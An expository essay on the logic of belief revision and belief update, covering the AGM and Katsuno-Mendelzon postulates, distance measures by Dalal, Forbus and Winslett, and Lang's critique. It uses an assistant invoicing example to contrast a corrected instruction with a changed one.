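# Belief revision, belief update and the two readings of a changed instruction

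## Why a new instruction can contradict an old one

Belief revision and belief update are two formal operations by which an agent (a person, a database, a piece of software) incorporates new information that may conflict with its existing beliefs. Revision corrects or completes the agent's beliefs about a situation that has stayed the same, while update adjusts them after the situation has changed. Logicians and computer scientists worked out this distinction for beliefs in the 1980s and early 1990s. It is also relevant to instructions, because an assistant that receives a new instruction has to decide what to do with the earlier ones.

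Suppose a user tells an assistant to invoice a client at 100 an hour, and the assistant sends one invoice a week. In week 4, after three invoices, the user writes, "The rate is 120."

Perhaps the rate was 120 from the start and the user got it wrong in week 1 by misreading the contract or copying an old figure. This is the correction reading, in which the new instruction gives what the user wanted all along and the old one was a mistake. Or perhaps the client has agreed to pay more from week 4. This is the change reading, in which the new instruction gives what the user wants from now on and the old one was right for the earlier weeks.

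Under either reading, the assistant bills this week's hours at 120, so nobody can tell from the fourth invoice which reading it adopted, or whether it noticed that there were two. The readings differ on the three invoices that the client already has. If 100 was always wrong, those invoices were wrong when the assistant sent them, and someone has to work out what the client still owes. If the rate has gone up, all three are correct, and changing them would introduce errors.

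The two instructions contradict each other only on the correction reading, because an hour worked in week 2 cannot have a rate of both 100 and 120. On the change reading, 100 applies to the first three weeks and 120 to the time after them, so they don't conflict. The instructions look contradictory because neither mentions a time, and a user correcting a mistake can write the same four words as a user announcing a rise.

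The computer scientists Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon drew a parallel distinction for beliefs in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, a paper they presented in 1991 and Peter Gärdenfors included in his 1992 volume *Belief Revision*. A knowledge base is a store of statements that a program treats as true. Update, in their words, means "bringing the knowledge base up to date when the world described by it changes". Revision is for new information about a static world, meaning that the facts in question have not changed between the old information and the new, though the agent may have been badly wrong about them.

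One of their examples of an update is the database command "increase Joe's salary by 5%". This is close to the invoice case, but the new salary is calculated from the old one, so whoever gives the command accepts that the old figure was right. "The rate is 120" gives only the new figure and leaves open whether the old one was right.

Revision also covers more than correcting mistakes. Bonanno (2024), in *A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision*, describes revision as adding to or correcting the agent's picture of an unchanged world, and update as what happens when the agent learns that the world itself might have changed. An assistant that had never heard a rate and now learned that it was 120 would also be revising, though it would have no earlier belief about the rate to give up.

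### Worlds, belief states and closeness

To compare the two operations, logicians describe what an agent believes in terms of worlds. A world is one complete way things could be, with every basic statement marked true or false. Bonanno uses two statements, "the light is on in room A" and "the light is on in room B", which give four worlds. Each further statement doubles the number, so ten statements give 1,024.

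An agent rarely knows which of these worlds is actual. Its belief state is the set of worlds it considers possible. In *Conditional Logics of Belief Change*, Friedman and Halpern say that an agent believes a statement exactly when it is true in all of those worlds. Bonanno's agent stands outside the two rooms and believes that the lights match, so its belief state contains the world with both lights on and the world with both lights off. It has no belief about whether room A is lit, because the answer differs between those worlds. It does believe that if room B is lit, room A is too.

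Now the agent learns that the light in room B is on. Suppose it learns this from a camera snapshot and is certain that nobody has entered either room. In this case, which is revision, the agent rules out the world where both lights are off and concludes that the light in room A is on too. Suppose instead that the agent watches a robot enter room B, where a motion-activated switch turns the light on if it was off. This case is update. If both lights were on before, they still are, but if both were off, only the light in room B is on now, so the agent can conclude nothing about room A.

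| World | Possible at first | Possible after the snapshot | Possible after the robot enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both lights on | yes | yes | yes |
| Only A on | no | no | no |
| Only B on | no | no | yes |
| Both lights off | yes | no | no |

The agent starts from the same beliefs and adds the same statement in both cases, but it ends up with different beliefs. After the robot enters, the agent has to readmit a world that it had excluded. It may have been right to exclude that world earlier, since the lights may well have matched until the robot went in. An assistant that takes the change reading is in the same position with the rate of 100.

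The robot case also depends on a closeness ordering, which ranks worlds by how near they are to a given world. If both lights were off, the agent moves to the world with only room B lit, which differs from the earlier situation in one statement. The world with both lights on would fit the news equally well, but it differs in two statements. When the agent is trying to get an unchanged situation right, the ordering instead ranks worlds by how plausible they are given what it believed before.

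Revision needs such a ranking when the new information fits none of the worlds in the belief state. The assistant in week 4 faces this if it takes the correction reading, since every world it considered possible had a rate of 100. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains this step with a picture that Adam Grove devised in 1988. The belief state is a disc surrounded by wider and wider circles, each of which includes worlds further from what the agent believed. The agent finds the narrowest circle that contains any world fitting the new information, and its new belief state consists of all the fitting worlds inside that circle.

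### Why the smallest change

Suppose the assistant also believes that the client pays within 30 days. The new rate of 120 doesn't conflict with this belief, but if consistency were the only requirement, the assistant could still respond to the rate by dropping the belief, along with the client's address and everything else it had on file. Logicians rule this out by requiring the smallest change that accommodates the new information. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, an agent should give up beliefs only when forced to, and then as few as possible.

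Revision and update both change as little as possible, but for different reasons. In revision, the agent keeps its other beliefs to preserve information, since an error in the hourly rate is no evidence that the client's address is wrong. In update, the agent relies on inertia, the assumption that facts stay the same until an action or event changes them, so it assumes that the client's office stays where it is when the rate rises. Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning about Action and Change*, find this assumption built into Katsuno and Mendelzon's account.

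Requiring the smallest change does not always settle which beliefs to give up. Suppose the assistant believes that the user took the rate from the contract, that the user copies figures correctly, and that the user's figure was 100. Together these imply that the contract rate is 100. If the assistant then learns that the contract rate was 120 all along, it has to give up at least one of the three beliefs, and logic alone does not determine which. Gärdenfors proposed that an agent should most readily give up the beliefs with the least explanatory power and informational value, so it would normally keep a law of nature over a report of a single fact. That is sensible advice, but the agent must already have the ranking, because the new information does not contain one.

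The same holds when the world has changed, and counting how many statements differ can then give the wrong answer. In *An Event-Based Abductive Model of Update*, Boutilier imagines a database with an employee called Fred, who earns $40,000 at a certain job level and works in either Purchasing or Finance. A new entry then gives his salary as $50,000. Raises are common in Purchasing and promotions are rare, so the nearest world is one where only his salary has changed. In Finance, a raise of that size comes only with a promotion, so the nearest world has Fred one level higher, even though more statements differ. The updated database should therefore hold that Fred's level is unchanged if he is in Purchasing and has gone up if he is in Finance.

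Boutilier objects that hardly anyone has a ranking of whole worlds. People do know roughly which events, such as a raise or a promotion, are likely and what those events bring about. He therefore has the agent first find the most plausible event that would explain the news and then work out what else that event would have changed. This seems to me the more natural description of what a good bookkeeper does on reading "The rate is 120". The bookkeeper would think of a renegotiated contract or a typing error well before thinking of sets of worlds.

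The principle of minimal change is best taken as a strong default, because in some cases the smallest change is wrong. Suppose a coin lies heads up, someone tosses it, and the agent learns only that it now shows heads or tails. This is consistent with what the agent already believed, so the smallest change leaves the coin heads up, although the agent no longer has any reason to think so. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues report a general result by Andreas Herzig and Omar Rifi that update operations that minimise change cannot deal properly with "either this or that" information.

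### Where the distinction came from

The difference between revision and update first surfaced in database research. Marianne Winslett recalls in her Stanford dissertation, *Updating Databases with Incomplete Information* (1987), that Arthur Keller got her started on incomplete information in the summer of 1983. Their joint article of July 1985, *On the Use of an Extended Relational Model to Handle Changing Incomplete Information*, which she signed as Marianne Winslett Wilkins, separated the modelling of incompletely known worlds from the modelling of changes in those worlds. In the same year Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published their theory of revision, known as AGM after their initials. Alchourrón and Makinson had previously studied changes in legal codes, so rules that replace other rules were part of the theory's background. But the AGM model doesn't represent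 time explicitly, and its formal input doesn't indicate whether the world has changed since the agent formed its beliefs. Winslett objected in 1988 that the theory did not suit a changing world. Katsuno and Mendelzon separated the two operations in 1991 and gave update its own postulates, the conditions that any acceptable update operation must meet.

### "Revise" and "update" in ordinary use

Few people outside this literature distinguish "revision" from "updating". An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls it common to reserve "revision" for new information about the world and "updating" for cases where the world has changed, but even specialists use the words loosely. Boutilier introduces Katsuno and Mendelzon's theory of update as a model for "revising beliefs about a changing world". Winslett, whose title includes "Updating", tells readers from artificial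 intelligence that she is studying the simplest type of belief revision. Statisticians speak of Bayesian updating when evidence changes a probability, even if the fact in question was fixed long ago.

Many papers on language models also use the words interchangeably, and say a model is "updating its beliefs" whether someone has pointed out an error or the facts have changed. Users do the same. Someone who has just noticed a typing error might write "Please update the rate to 120", and someone whose client has just signed a new contract might write "the revised rate is 120". In the technical sense, the first is a revision and the second an update, because the distinction depends on whether the situation changed, not on the verb.

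## How revision and update compute a new belief state

An agent revises or updates its beliefs using a rule that takes its old belief state and one new statement, the input, and returns a new belief state. The simplest rule is addition: the agent keeps the worlds in which the input is true and discards the others. Addition was enough after the camera snapshot in the two-room example, because room B was lit in one of the worlds the agent considered possible. Addition fails if the input is false in every world the agent considers possible, since no worlds remain. It can also fail if the situation has changed, because the remaining worlds may not include the actual one, as could have happened after the robot entered room B.

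Logicians approach these harder cases by writing postulates and by describing procedures for selecting worlds. A representation theorem states that the rules meeting the postulates are exactly those that a certain kind of procedure generates. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson wrote the postulates for revision, and Katsuno and Mendelzon proved a representation theorem for them. In the volume that Gärdenfors edited, Katsuno and Mendelzon then argued that no single set of postulates would suit every application, and they wrote a second set for update, with its own representation theorem.

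### The AGM postulates for revision

Let K be the set of all statements the agent believes, and let A be the input. Simple addition produces K + A, which contains every statement in K, A itself, and everything that follows from them together. Revision produces K ∗ A. The notation X ⊆ Y means that every statement in X is also in Y. An agent that considers fewer worlds possible believes more statements, so K + A usually contains more statements than K and allows fewer worlds.

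| Postulate | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| K∗1 | K ∗ A is closed under logical consequence | The agent believes whatever follows from its new beliefs. |
| K∗2 | A is in K ∗ A | The agent believes the input. |
| K∗3 | K ∗ A ⊆ K + A | Revision produces no belief that simple addition would not produce. |
| K∗4 | If "not A" is not in K, then K + A ⊆ K ∗ A | If the input doesn't contradict the old beliefs, the agent keeps them all and adds the input. |
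| K∗5 | K ∗ A is inconsistent if and only if A is | Only a self-contradictory input leads to contradictory beliefs. |
| K∗6 | If A and B are logically equivalent, K ∗ A = K ∗ B | The wording of the input makes no difference. |
| K∗7 | K ∗ (A and B) ⊆ (K ∗ A) + B | Revising by A and then adding B gives at least the beliefs that revising by both together gives. |
| K∗8 | If "not B" is not in K ∗ A, then (K ∗ A) + B ⊆ K ∗ (A and B) | If B is compatible with the beliefs revised by A, it gives no more than those beliefs either. |

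K∗2 gives the input absolute priority. An agent must believe whatever it accepts as an input, so if it distrusts the source, it has to settle its doubts before it revises. Dalal adopts the same principle in *Investigations Into a Theory of Knowledge Base Revision* and acknowledges that it relies completely on the new information being true.

K∗3 and K∗4 make revision the same as addition whenever the input is compatible with what the agent believes. When the input contradicts K, K∗4 doesn't apply, and K∗3 rules nothing out because K + A is inconsistent and so contains every statement in the language. K∗2 and K∗5 then require the agent to give up some of its beliefs, but they don't determine which ones.

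Some early database methods violated K∗6. Dalal gives the example of a database that holds a and b and receives the input "a and b are not both true". If the database stored a and b as separate entries, two of the earlier methods gave the result that exactly one of them was still true. If it stored the single entry "a and b", the same methods discarded the whole entry and left only the information that at least one was false.

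The last two postulates concern inputs with several parts. Suppose the assistant from the invoice example learns in one message that the contract rate was 120 all along and that the contract runs until June. If the June date is consistent with what the assistant would believe after revising by the rate alone, K∗7 and K∗8 require revising by the whole message to give the same result as revising by the rate and then simply adding the date.

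### One ranking for the whole belief state

The postulates don't tell the agent which beliefs to drop. Katsuno and Mendelzon's theorem shows that a ranking of worlds fills this gap. Aravanis (2021), in *Relevance in Belief Update*, states the theorem in terms of a closeness ordering, written ≤K, that covers all worlds. Any two worlds are comparable in it, though they may tie. The worlds in the agent's belief state share the lowest rank, and every other world ranks above them. A lower rank means that the world is more plausible, given what the agent believed. To revise by A, the agent takes all the worlds in which A is true and keeps the lowest-ranked:

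worlds of K ∗ A = the lowest worlds of A under ≤K

The theorem is that a revision operation meets all eight postulates if and only if it can be generated from orderings of this kind, one for each possible K. Grove's nested circles are a diagram of the same ordering.

Such an ordering satisfies the postulates. If A is true somewhere in the belief state, the lowest-ranked worlds where A is true are those that simple addition would keep, as K∗3 and K∗4 require. If A is true nowhere in the belief state, the agent looks further up the ranking and finds worlds where it is true, unless A is a contradiction. K∗7 and K∗8 hold because the agent uses the same ranking for every input, so if B is also true in some of the lowest-ranked worlds where A is true, those are the lowest-ranked worlds where both are true.

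Conversely, one can recover the ranking from how an agent revises. To compare two worlds outside the belief state, one has the agent revise by a statement true in only those two. K∗2 and K∗5 guarantee that the new belief state contains at least one of them. If it contains only one, that world ranks lower, and if it contains both, they tie. K∗7 and K∗8 ensure that these comparisons form one ranking, so that no world ranks both above and below another. Katsuno and Mendelzon proved this for propositional logic with finitely many atoms (basic statements). Sauerwald (2021) generalised their approach to every logic with a classical model-theoretic semantics.

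The theorem barely constrains how an agent ranks the worlds outside its belief state. The ranking can even put them all level. An agent with that ranking, on learning that the contract rate was 120 all along, would keep every world in which the rate was 120, whatever the client's address or payment terms. It would forget everything except the new rate and what follows from it. Dalal notes that this drastic operation meets all the postulates. To keep the change small, the agent needs a ranking that distinguishes slightly different worlds from very different ones.

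### The Katsuno-Mendelzon postulates for update

For update, Katsuno and Mendelzon let K be a single statement that sums up everything the agent believes. Such a statement always exists when there are finitely many atoms. K ⋄ A is the statement that sums up the agent's beliefs after an update by A. *Compositional Belief Update* (Delgrande, Jin and Pelletier, 2008) lists the eight conditions that K ⋄ A must meet.

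| Postulate | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| U1 | K ⋄ A implies A | The agent believes the input. |
| U2 | If K implies A, then K ⋄ A is equivalent to K | If the agent already believed the input, nothing changes. |
| U3 | If K and A are each consistent, so is K ⋄ A | An agent with consistent beliefs can take in any consistent input. |
| U4 | Equivalent beliefs and equivalent inputs give equivalent results | Wording makes no difference. |
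| U5 | "(K ⋄ A) and B" implies K ⋄ (A and B) | An outcome of A in which B happens to be true is also an outcome of "A and B". |
| U6 | If K ⋄ A implies B and K ⋄ B implies A, then K ⋄ A and K ⋄ B are equivalent | If making either statement true makes the other true as well, the results are the same. |
| U7 | If K describes a single world, "(K ⋄ A) and (K ⋄ B)" implies K ⋄ (A or B) | From a single world, an outcome of A that is also an outcome of B is an outcome of "A or B". |
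| U8 | (K₁ or K₂) ⋄ A is equivalent to "(K₁ ⋄ A) or (K₂ ⋄ A)" | An agent unsure between two situations updates each of them and allows for both results. |

Several of the update postulates have close counterparts among the revision postulates, with U1 corresponding to K∗2, U4 to K∗6 and U5 to K∗7. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues point out that U2 doesn't suit a system that passes through temporary states, such as a traffic light on amber, because it expresses inertia. They also describe cases where U3 is too strong, since no event leads from a world where someone is dead to one where that person is alive. Herzig and Rifi (1999), in *Propositional belief base update and minimal change*, reject some of the other postulates.

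U2 is also weaker than K∗4. It applies only when the agent already believes the input, whereas K∗4 applies whenever the agent does not believe the opposite. If the agent has no opinion about the input, revision must add it to the existing beliefs, but update may give a different result.

### Why update treats each world separately

U8 has the largest effect on how update works. Suppose the belief state contains three worlds, and the statements w₁, w₂ and w₃ each describe one of them completely. Everything the agent believes then amounts to "w₁ or w₂ or w₃". Applying U8 once separates w₁ from the other two, and applying it again separates w₂ from w₃:

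(w₁ or w₂ or w₃) ⋄ A = (w₁ ⋄ A) or (w₂ ⋄ A) or (w₃ ⋄ A)

The same steps work for any number of worlds, so an update operation's results for single worlds completely determine its results for larger belief states. The outcome for w₂ can't depend on whether the agent also considered w₁ possible. Lang, in *Belief Update Revisited*, stresses that under U8 the agent therefore can't eliminate any of its old worlds in light of the input. Every old world contributes at least one outcome.

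Katsuno and Mendelzon's second theorem describes how each world contributes. Every world w has its own closeness ordering, ≤w, in which w is strictly closer to itself than any other world is. The agent goes through its belief state one world at a time, finds the worlds nearest to each that make the input true, and pools the results:

worlds of K ⋄ A = for each world w of K, the nearest worlds of A under ≤w, taken together

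An operation meets U1 to U8 if and only if orderings of this kind generate it. Each ordering may be partial, so two worlds can be incomparable, meaning that neither is nearer to w and they are not tied. If two worlds of A are incomparable and no other world of A is nearer to w than either, the agent keeps both. Katsuno and Mendelzon also give a stronger postulate, U9, which replaces U6 and U7 and makes all worlds comparable.

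Revision and update are like two ways for friends in different parts of a city to choose a pharmacy. Under revision, they find the friend who is closest to a pharmacy and all go to that pharmacy, however far it is for the others. Under update, each friend goes to the pharmacy nearest to them, so they may end up at several.

### The book and the magazine

Katsuno and Mendelzon illustrated the need for separate postulates with a robot in a badly lit room. In Aravanis's version, an agent looks into the room and sees that either a book or a magazine is on the table, but not both, and it can't tell which. It instructs the robot to put the book on the floor. If the book is on the table, the robot moves it, and otherwise the robot does nothing. The agent doesn't see what happens but knows that the robot has succeeded, so the input is "the book is not on the table".

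The agent begins with two worlds, one with only the book on the table and one with only the magazine there. The input is true in the second world, so it is compatible with what the agent believes. K∗3 and K∗4 therefore require the agent simply to add the input to its beliefs. This rules out the world with the book on the table, so the agent concludes that the magazine is on the table. Every operation that meets the AGM postulates gives this answer, whatever the ranking. But if the book was on the table at first, the magazine was on the floor and the robot never touched it, so, as Aravanis remarks, the magazine would have had to move onto the table by itself.

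Update takes the worlds one by one.

| World at first | Nearest world without the book on the table | What happened to the magazine |
|---|---|---|
| Only the book on the table | Nothing on the table | It stayed on the floor |
| Only the magazine on the table | Only the magazine on the table | It stayed on the table |

In the first row, an empty table differs from the initial world only in the position of the book, while a table with only the magazine on it differs in the positions of both objects. In the second row, the input is already true, so the world stays as it is. After pooling the two results, the agent believes that the book is off the table and has no belief about where the magazine is. This sensible conclusion follows under the usual measures of distance, but Aravanis proved that the update postulates also allow orderings that reproduce the odd conclusion.

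Revision violates U8 in this example. If revision makes the fewest possible changes, an agent who knew that only the book was on the table would conclude that the table is empty, and an agent who knew that only the magazine was there would change nothing. If an agent that considers both worlds possible pooled these results, as U8 requires, it would leave open whether the magazine is on the table, but K∗4 forces it to conclude that the magazine is there.

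Revision's conclusion would be right if, as with the camera snapshot, nothing had moved and the agent had only learned that the book was not on the table.

### Measuring the distance between worlds

The theorems do not specify which orderings to use, so anyone building a program for revision or update has to supply them. Three proposals from 1988 became standard examples.

Dalal proposed a revision operation that measures change by the number of atoms whose truth value is switched. The agent starts with the worlds in its belief state. If the input is false in all of them, it adds every world it can reach by switching one atom, then two, and so on. It stops as soon as the input is true in at least one world, and keeps all the worlds found so far in which the input is true. Dalal counted every atom equally so as not to favour any of them. This is hard to reconcile with Gärdenfors's view that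 an agent should give up some beliefs more readily than others, and Dalal mentions treating atoms unequally as a possible extension.

Counting can also produce an update operation. Forbus (1988), in *Introducing Actions into Qualitative Simulation*, wanted a program to reason about physical processes together with an agent's actions. In his test case, the program had to find a way to boil water in a kitchen with a tap, a stove and a movable pot. An action such as moving the pot might leave several candidates for the next state. After checking that the candidates were consistent and, where possible, involved no sudden jumps in physical quantities, the program kept those that shared the most assumptions with the state before the action. When every state settles the same atoms, these are the candidates that change the fewest atoms, which is how logicians usually define the Forbus operator. Forbus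 measures distance in nearly the same way as Dalal, but minimizes it from each state separately rather than from the belief state as a whole.

Winslett (1988), in *Reasoning about Action Using a Possible Models Approach*, also changes each world separately but compares sets of changes instead of counting them. One outcome is nearer than another only if the atoms it changes are a proper subset of those the other changes. Suppose three lights, A, B and C, are off, and the agent learns that either A alone has come on or B and C have come on together. By Forbus's count, the agent concludes that only A has come on, because that takes one change instead of two. Under Winslett's definition, neither set of changes contains the other, so neither outcome is nearer and the agent keeps both.

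Winslett's main example is a living room that a robot called Tyro looks after for its owner, Aunt Agatha. A television blocks one of the room's two ventilation ducts and a birdcage blocks the other, so the room is stuffy. A newspaper and a magazine lie on the floor. When Aunt Agatha asks Tyro to move the television to the floor, we would expect nothing else to move and the room to become less stuffy. But Winslett's method also keeps an outcome in which the magazine moves onto the free duct. This outcome moves an extra object but leaves the duct blocked and the room stuffy, so neither outcome's set of changes contains the other's. The method yields six outcomes in all. Counting changes wouldn't decide between these two, because each changes four atoms. Winslett's solution is to minimise changes of location before changes in blockage or stuffiness, which leaves only the expected outcome, but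 someone still has to know enough about rooms to set that priority.

In 1990 Winslett described a weaker operation, which Delgrande and colleagues compare with the 1988 method. It allows any change to the atoms in the input, as long as the input is true afterward, and leaves all other atoms unchanged. The two operations give the same result for the book and the magazine. They differ when both objects are off the floor and the robot has to put at least one of them there. The agent concludes under the 1988 method that exactly one is now on the floor, while the 1990 method also allows for both being there.

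### An input that contradicts every world

In the book-and-magazine example, the input was true in one of the worlds the agent considered possible. In the three-room version of Bonanno's example, it is true in none. The agent still believes the lights in rooms A and B match, and also believes the light in room C is off. If we write 1 for on and 0 for off, in the order A, B, C, its belief state contains the worlds 110 and 000. It then receives the input "b and c", meaning the lights in rooms B and C are on.

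Room C is dark in both worlds the agent considers possible, so simply adding the input would leave no possible worlds. The input is true in two worlds, 111 and 011, which differ only in room A. Each distance below is the number of atoms that change.

| World in the belief state | Distance to 111 | Distance to 011 | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 1 (C changes) | 2 (A and C change) | 111 |
| 000 | 3 (A, B and C change) | 2 (B and C change) | 011 |

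To revise with Dalal's operation, the agent finds the smallest distance in the whole table. This is 1, from 110 to 111, so the agent keeps only 111 and concludes that the light in room A is on. It rules out 011 because that world differs from both 110 and 000 in two atoms.

To update with Forbus's operation, the agent reads the table one row at a time. The nearest world to 110 is 111, and the nearest to 000 is 011, so the agent keeps 111 and 011 and has no belief about room A. Winslett's operation gives the same result, because changing C is a subset of changing A and C, and changing B and C is a subset of changing all three. Both operations find the nearest outcome for each world separately, so it doesn't matter that 000 needs two changes and 110 only one.

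The two results fit different situations. In the first, nobody has entered any of the rooms, and the agent sees snapshots from cameras in B and C. It was wrong about room C, but it has no reason to doubt that A and B match, so room A must be lit. In the second, the robot has gone into B and C and triggered their switches. If A and B were both dark before, they no longer match, and A may still be dark.

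Dalal also found a way to calculate the revision without listing worlds. The agent allows for an error about one atom at a time. If it may be wrong about the light in A, or about the one in B, it keeps only the belief that C is off. If it may be wrong about C, it keeps only the belief that A and B match. Allowing for one error, then, either C is off or A and B match. The input says that C is on, so A and B match, and since B is on, A is on too. Each round of this method still requires a test of logical consistency. Dalal points out that such tests are NP-complete in general, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

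When an agent uses the same count of atoms for both operations, every world that remains after revision also remains after update, because a pair of worlds that is the closest in the whole table is also the closest in its own row. Delgrande and colleagues use this relationship to compute revision in two steps. The agent first finds the worlds that an update would produce, then discards those that are not at the shortest distance from the belief state.

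### When the input fits what the agent believes

If the input is compatible with what the agent believes, revision simply adds it to those beliefs, but update may give a different result, as in the example of the book and the magazine. Update keeps each world in which the input is already true, because that world is its own nearest outcome. It moves the remaining worlds, which simple addition would discard, to their nearest outcomes, and some of those outcomes may not have been in the original belief state. An updated belief state therefore contains every world that simple addition would leave, and sometimes more.

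Bonanno derives the same result from the postulates. Any input A is equivalent to "A and (B or not B)", because "B or not B" is true in every world, so by U4 updating by either statement gives the same beliefs. By U5, updating by the longer statement gives no beliefs beyond those obtained by updating by "B or not B" and then adding A. The agent already believes "B or not B", so by U2 that first update changes nothing. Therefore, every belief that results from updating by A also results from simply adding A.

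When the input is compatible with the agent's beliefs, update never gives more beliefs than revision and often gives fewer. The two agree if the agent already believed the input, because neither changes anything. They also agree if update moves every world where the input is false to a world the agent already considered possible. Suppose the agent knows that there is a book on the table but not whether there is a magazine, and a robot makes sure that there is a magazine on it. Both operations then give one world, with both objects on the table.

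### When the old beliefs contradict each other

An agent's records may also contradict one another before any input arrives. Suppose one of the assistant's entries gives the contract rate in week 2 as 100 and another gives it as 120. No world fits both entries, so the assistant's belief state is empty. Revision by a consistent input restores consistent beliefs and update does not, which Bonanno identifies as an important difference between the operations.

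Update can't repair contradictory beliefs, because it works by moving the agent's existing worlds, and contradictory beliefs leave none to move. The same result follows from U2, which leaves beliefs unchanged when they already imply the input, since contradictory beliefs imply every statement. A bookkeeper who found both rates on file would likewise have to work out which one was right before recording a rise.

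K∗5, by contrast, guarantees a consistent result whenever the input is consistent. Revision ranks all worlds, including those outside the belief state, so there is always a lowest-ranked world among those where the input is true. If the assistant learns that the rate in week 2 was 120, it can accept that and have consistent beliefs again. But the assistant needs a ranking that does not depend on the worlds in its belief state. Dalal's method counts changes from those worlds, so when there are none, it needs a separate rule, such as believing only the input and what follows from it.

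## What each operation takes as input and what it concludes about the past

The postulates specify what an agent must believe after it receives an input, but not what kind of information the input may be. Lang argued in 2007 that an agent that updates is predicting the result of an action, and that an agent that observes a change needs a different operation. Katsuno and Mendelzon describe update as bringing a knowledge base up to date when the world changes. Their description suggests that an agent should update whenever it finds out that something has changed, which Lang argued is a misunderstanding.

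### Seeing Bob leave

In Lang's example, an agent believes that exactly one of Alice and Bob is in the office, and that both tend to stay there once they are in. The agent then sees Bob walk out. Bob must have been in the office, so Alice wasn't, and nothing suggests that she has arrived since. The agent should conclude that the office is now empty.

Let A mean that Alice is in the office and B that Bob is. The input is "not B". By U8, which makes the agent update each world separately, the calculation runs as follows:

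[(A and not B) or (not A and B)] ⋄ not B

= [(A and not B) ⋄ not B] or [(not A and B) ⋄ not B]

= (A and not B) or (not A and not B)

= not B

If only Alice was in, Bob is already out and nothing changes. If only Bob was in, the nearest world without him is the empty office. After pooling the two results, the agent believes that Bob is out and has no belief about whether Alice is in.

To conclude that the office is empty, the agent would also have to change the world with only Alice in it into one where the office is empty. Lang points out that this would make sense only if Bob's absence caused Alice's, and here it didn't. The agent ought to rule out the world with only Alice in it, since Bob's departure is evidence of who was there before. But U8 doesn't allow this, and as long as the agent keeps that world, it must also keep whatever that world turns into.

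### Update as the action "make this true"

Researchers who study planning distinguish an action's physical effects from what the agent learns by performing it. Tossing a coin and looking at it has both kinds of effect. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues give deleting a file as an example of an action without feedback: the agent knows in advance that the file will be gone, and carrying out the deletion tells it nothing more. To predict the result of such an action, the agent considers each possible world in turn:

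worlds after the action = for each world w of K, the worlds to which the action can lead from w, taken together

This has the same form as U8. Lang concludes that updating by a statement amounts to predicting the result of the action "make this statement true". The action returns no information, so the agent's beliefs afterwards are the ones it predicted.

He compares the agent to someone who orders a robot to look at the real state of the world and, whatever it finds, to make the statement true according to certain rules. The robot never reports back. The choice of update operation determines the rules. Under Winslett's 1988 method, for instance, the robot must change no more than necessary.

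If the agent had sent the robot to make sure that Bob was out of the office, "not B" would be the right conclusion. The robot might have found Bob and sent him away, or found Alice and done nothing, and the agent would not be told which.

Dupin de Saint-Cyr (2026), in *Formalization of belief change and stories in AI*, uses a box that holds either an apple or a banana to contrast revision with update. In her revision case, the agent hears that the box contains no apple. In her update case, the agent hears that the apple thief has been there. The table adds a third case, in which the agent sees the thief carry off an apple, because only this case resembles seeing Bob leave.

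| What the agent learns | What was in the box before | What is in the box now |
|---|---|---|
| There is no apple in the box, and nothing has moved | The banana | The banana |
| The apple thief has been there | The apple or the banana | Nothing or the banana |
| The thief left with the apple | The apple | Nothing |

The agent learns nothing about what was in the box from hearing of the thief's visit, so it cannot conclude that the box is empty until it sees the stolen apple, which is evidence of what the box held.

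Lang proves that an action corresponds to an update operation that satisfies U1 to U8 exactly when the action is possible in every world and repeating it would change nothing further. Switching a light off qualifies, but flipping its switch doesn't, because a second flip undoes the first.

An agent can still reason backwards from an action's result, but this takes a separate calculation, which Lang calls reverse update. Suppose a robot has made sure that a book or a magazine is on the floor, moving no more than necessary, and the agent then learns that the book is there. Before the robot acted, either the book was already on the floor or neither object was. The magazine can't have been there alone, because the robot would then have had no reason to touch the book. The agent infers this from the later report on the book, a kind of information that update leaves out.

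### Revising statements that carry a time

For the office example, Lang recommends revision with time-stamped statements, which name the time they are about. Revision allows the world to change as long as the statements describing it keep their truth values, a point he takes from Friedman and Halpern's *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II*. Unlike "Bob is in the office", the statement "Bob was in the office at nine" does not become false when he leaves. An agent can therefore revise its beliefs about any time, past or present. Delgrande and colleagues mention an agent that investigates a past event to try to work out what was true when it happened.

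The agent also needs persistence assumptions, which link each time to the next. In the office example, it assumes that Alice is in at time 2 if and only if she was in at time 1, and likewise for Bob. Seeing Bob leave tells the agent that he was in at time 1 and out at time 2. Since exactly one of them was in at time 1, Alice was out then, and by persistence she is still out at time 2. The agent gives up only its assumption that Bob would stay.

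The result depends on including both facts about Bob. If the agent only sees him in the corridor at time 2, he could have been out all along, which is consistent with everything the agent believes, including both persistence assumptions. The agent would therefore conclude that Alice has been in the office the whole time. Lang says in a footnote that seeing Bob leave and later seeing him outside lead to the same conclusion, but this holds only if the agent also knows that someone has moved. In that case either Alice or Bob has left, and whichever of them left, the smallest change leaves the office empty.

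In Lang's other example, Alice heads the computer science laboratory and Bob heads the mathematics laboratory on Monday. Heads usually stay in post for a long time, so the agent expects both to still be there on Tuesday and Wednesday. On Tuesday it learns that one of them has resigned, but not which. On Wednesday it learns that Charles now heads the mathematics laboratory. The table shows which original heads the agent believes to be in post on each day.

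| After the news on | In post on Monday | In post on Tuesday | In post on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Both | Both | Both |
| Tuesday | Both | Exactly one | Exactly one |
| Wednesday | Both | Alice | Alice |

Tuesday's news contradicts the expectation that both Alice and Bob would stay, so the agent gives up one persistence assumption without knowing which. Wednesday's news is consistent with what the agent now believes, so the agent adds it without giving anything up. Because this news rules out that Alice resigned, the agent also learns that Bob was the one who resigned on Tuesday.

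An agent that used update would reach the right beliefs on Tuesday, though Lang says this is only by chance, because its beliefs on Monday were complete. On Wednesday it would reach the wrong ones. It would update the world where Bob had resigned to one with Alice and Charles in post, and the world where Alice had resigned to one where Charles has replaced Bob and is the only one in post. It would then have no belief about whether Alice was in post. That would be the right prediction if the agent had ordered "demote Bob and appoint Charles", but it gave no such order.

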